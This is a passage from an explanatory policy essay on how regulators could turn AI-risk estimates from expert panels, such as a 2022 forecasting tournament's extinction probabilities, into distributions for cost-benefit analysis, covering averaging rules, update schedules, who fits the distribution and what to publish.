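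In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, while three-quarters of the superforecasters were at or below 1 percent. The ordinary average of the two medians is 1.7 percent, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.1 percent. A panel that published either average alone would hide both the disagreement between the groups and its own choice of averaging rule.

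A regulator can still combine estimates that a panel keeps separate, as the working group did when it averaged published 95th percentiles. Jackson and colleagues think averaging is sometimes appropriate, and mention a method from weather forecasting that weights each model by its predictive skill. Weather forecasters can measure that skill every day, but an AI panel can't because there are no observed AI catastrophes to compare predictions with.

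Running the cost-benefit analysis once for each distribution would be safer. Jackson and colleagues point out that models may differ on total damage and still rank the possible measures in the same order. Suppose the benefits of rules A and B are $5 billion and $2 billion under one model, but $500 million and $200 million under another. If each rule costs $1 billion, A is the better rule under both models, but only the first model's estimates justify adopting either, so agreement on the ranking doesn't settle whether to regulate.

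Separate distributions are also easier to keep current. IPCC assessments take six to seven years, while the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports annually and can issue briefs in between. Its next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that working groups publish twice a year, with extra reports on urgent topics. Most participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger updates in addition to scheduled ones.

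Writing quickly leaves less time for scrutiny. According to the UN's transcript of the launch, the panel wrote its July report in about a month and a half, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. A brief could reasonably revise one distribution when new data arrive, but the panel should wait for a full review before changing a headline probability.

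### Who should do the fitting?

The regulator should fit the distribution and take responsibility for it, and the panel's authors should explain what their findings mean. The AR4 authors whom the working group consulted in 2010 could have said whether "about 3 degrees" was meant as a median, and whether most of the probability outside the likely range lay above it, but readers still don't know whether anyone asked them.

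If a few authors advise a regulator privately, the regulator may present their opinions as the panel's. According to the United Nations, members of its AI panel serve in a personal capacity, so none of them can speak for the others. A regulator should therefore put its questions in writing, and the panel should publish its answers. The panel could explain whether a central value is a mean, or whether two estimates rest on the same data. If the evidence doesn't favour one tail over another, the panel should say so and leave the choice to the regulator. It should also answer before it learns how each interpretation would affect the proposed rule.

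Authors who help with the fit shouldn't review it afterwards. Jackson and colleagues report a similar concern about organisations that provide services to AI developers and later audit them. Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models. This would use developers' knowledge, but developers would have a financial interest in a thin tail, so the evaluators would need their own data.

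Along with its final number, the regulator should publish:

- the panel's exact words, next to a list of everything the regulator added
- the results in dollars for each plausible tail and each reading of the central value
- the share of the expected loss that comes from values above the panel's likely range
- the code and the random draws, so that others can substitute a different distribution
- the kinds of new evidence that would lead to a revision

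In 2010 the working group gave dollar figures for only one of its four curves. In the invented example, the third item would be 43 percent with the mild tail and 83 percent with the severe one, so readers would see that the result depends mostly on a value the panel never gave.

Some details of AI risk models could help attackers. The workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. But companies and the public can't challenge the tail of a distribution if they can't see it. A regulator could publish the final distribution and the effect of each main assumption, keep the attack methods confidential, and have an independent body with full access repeat the calculation.
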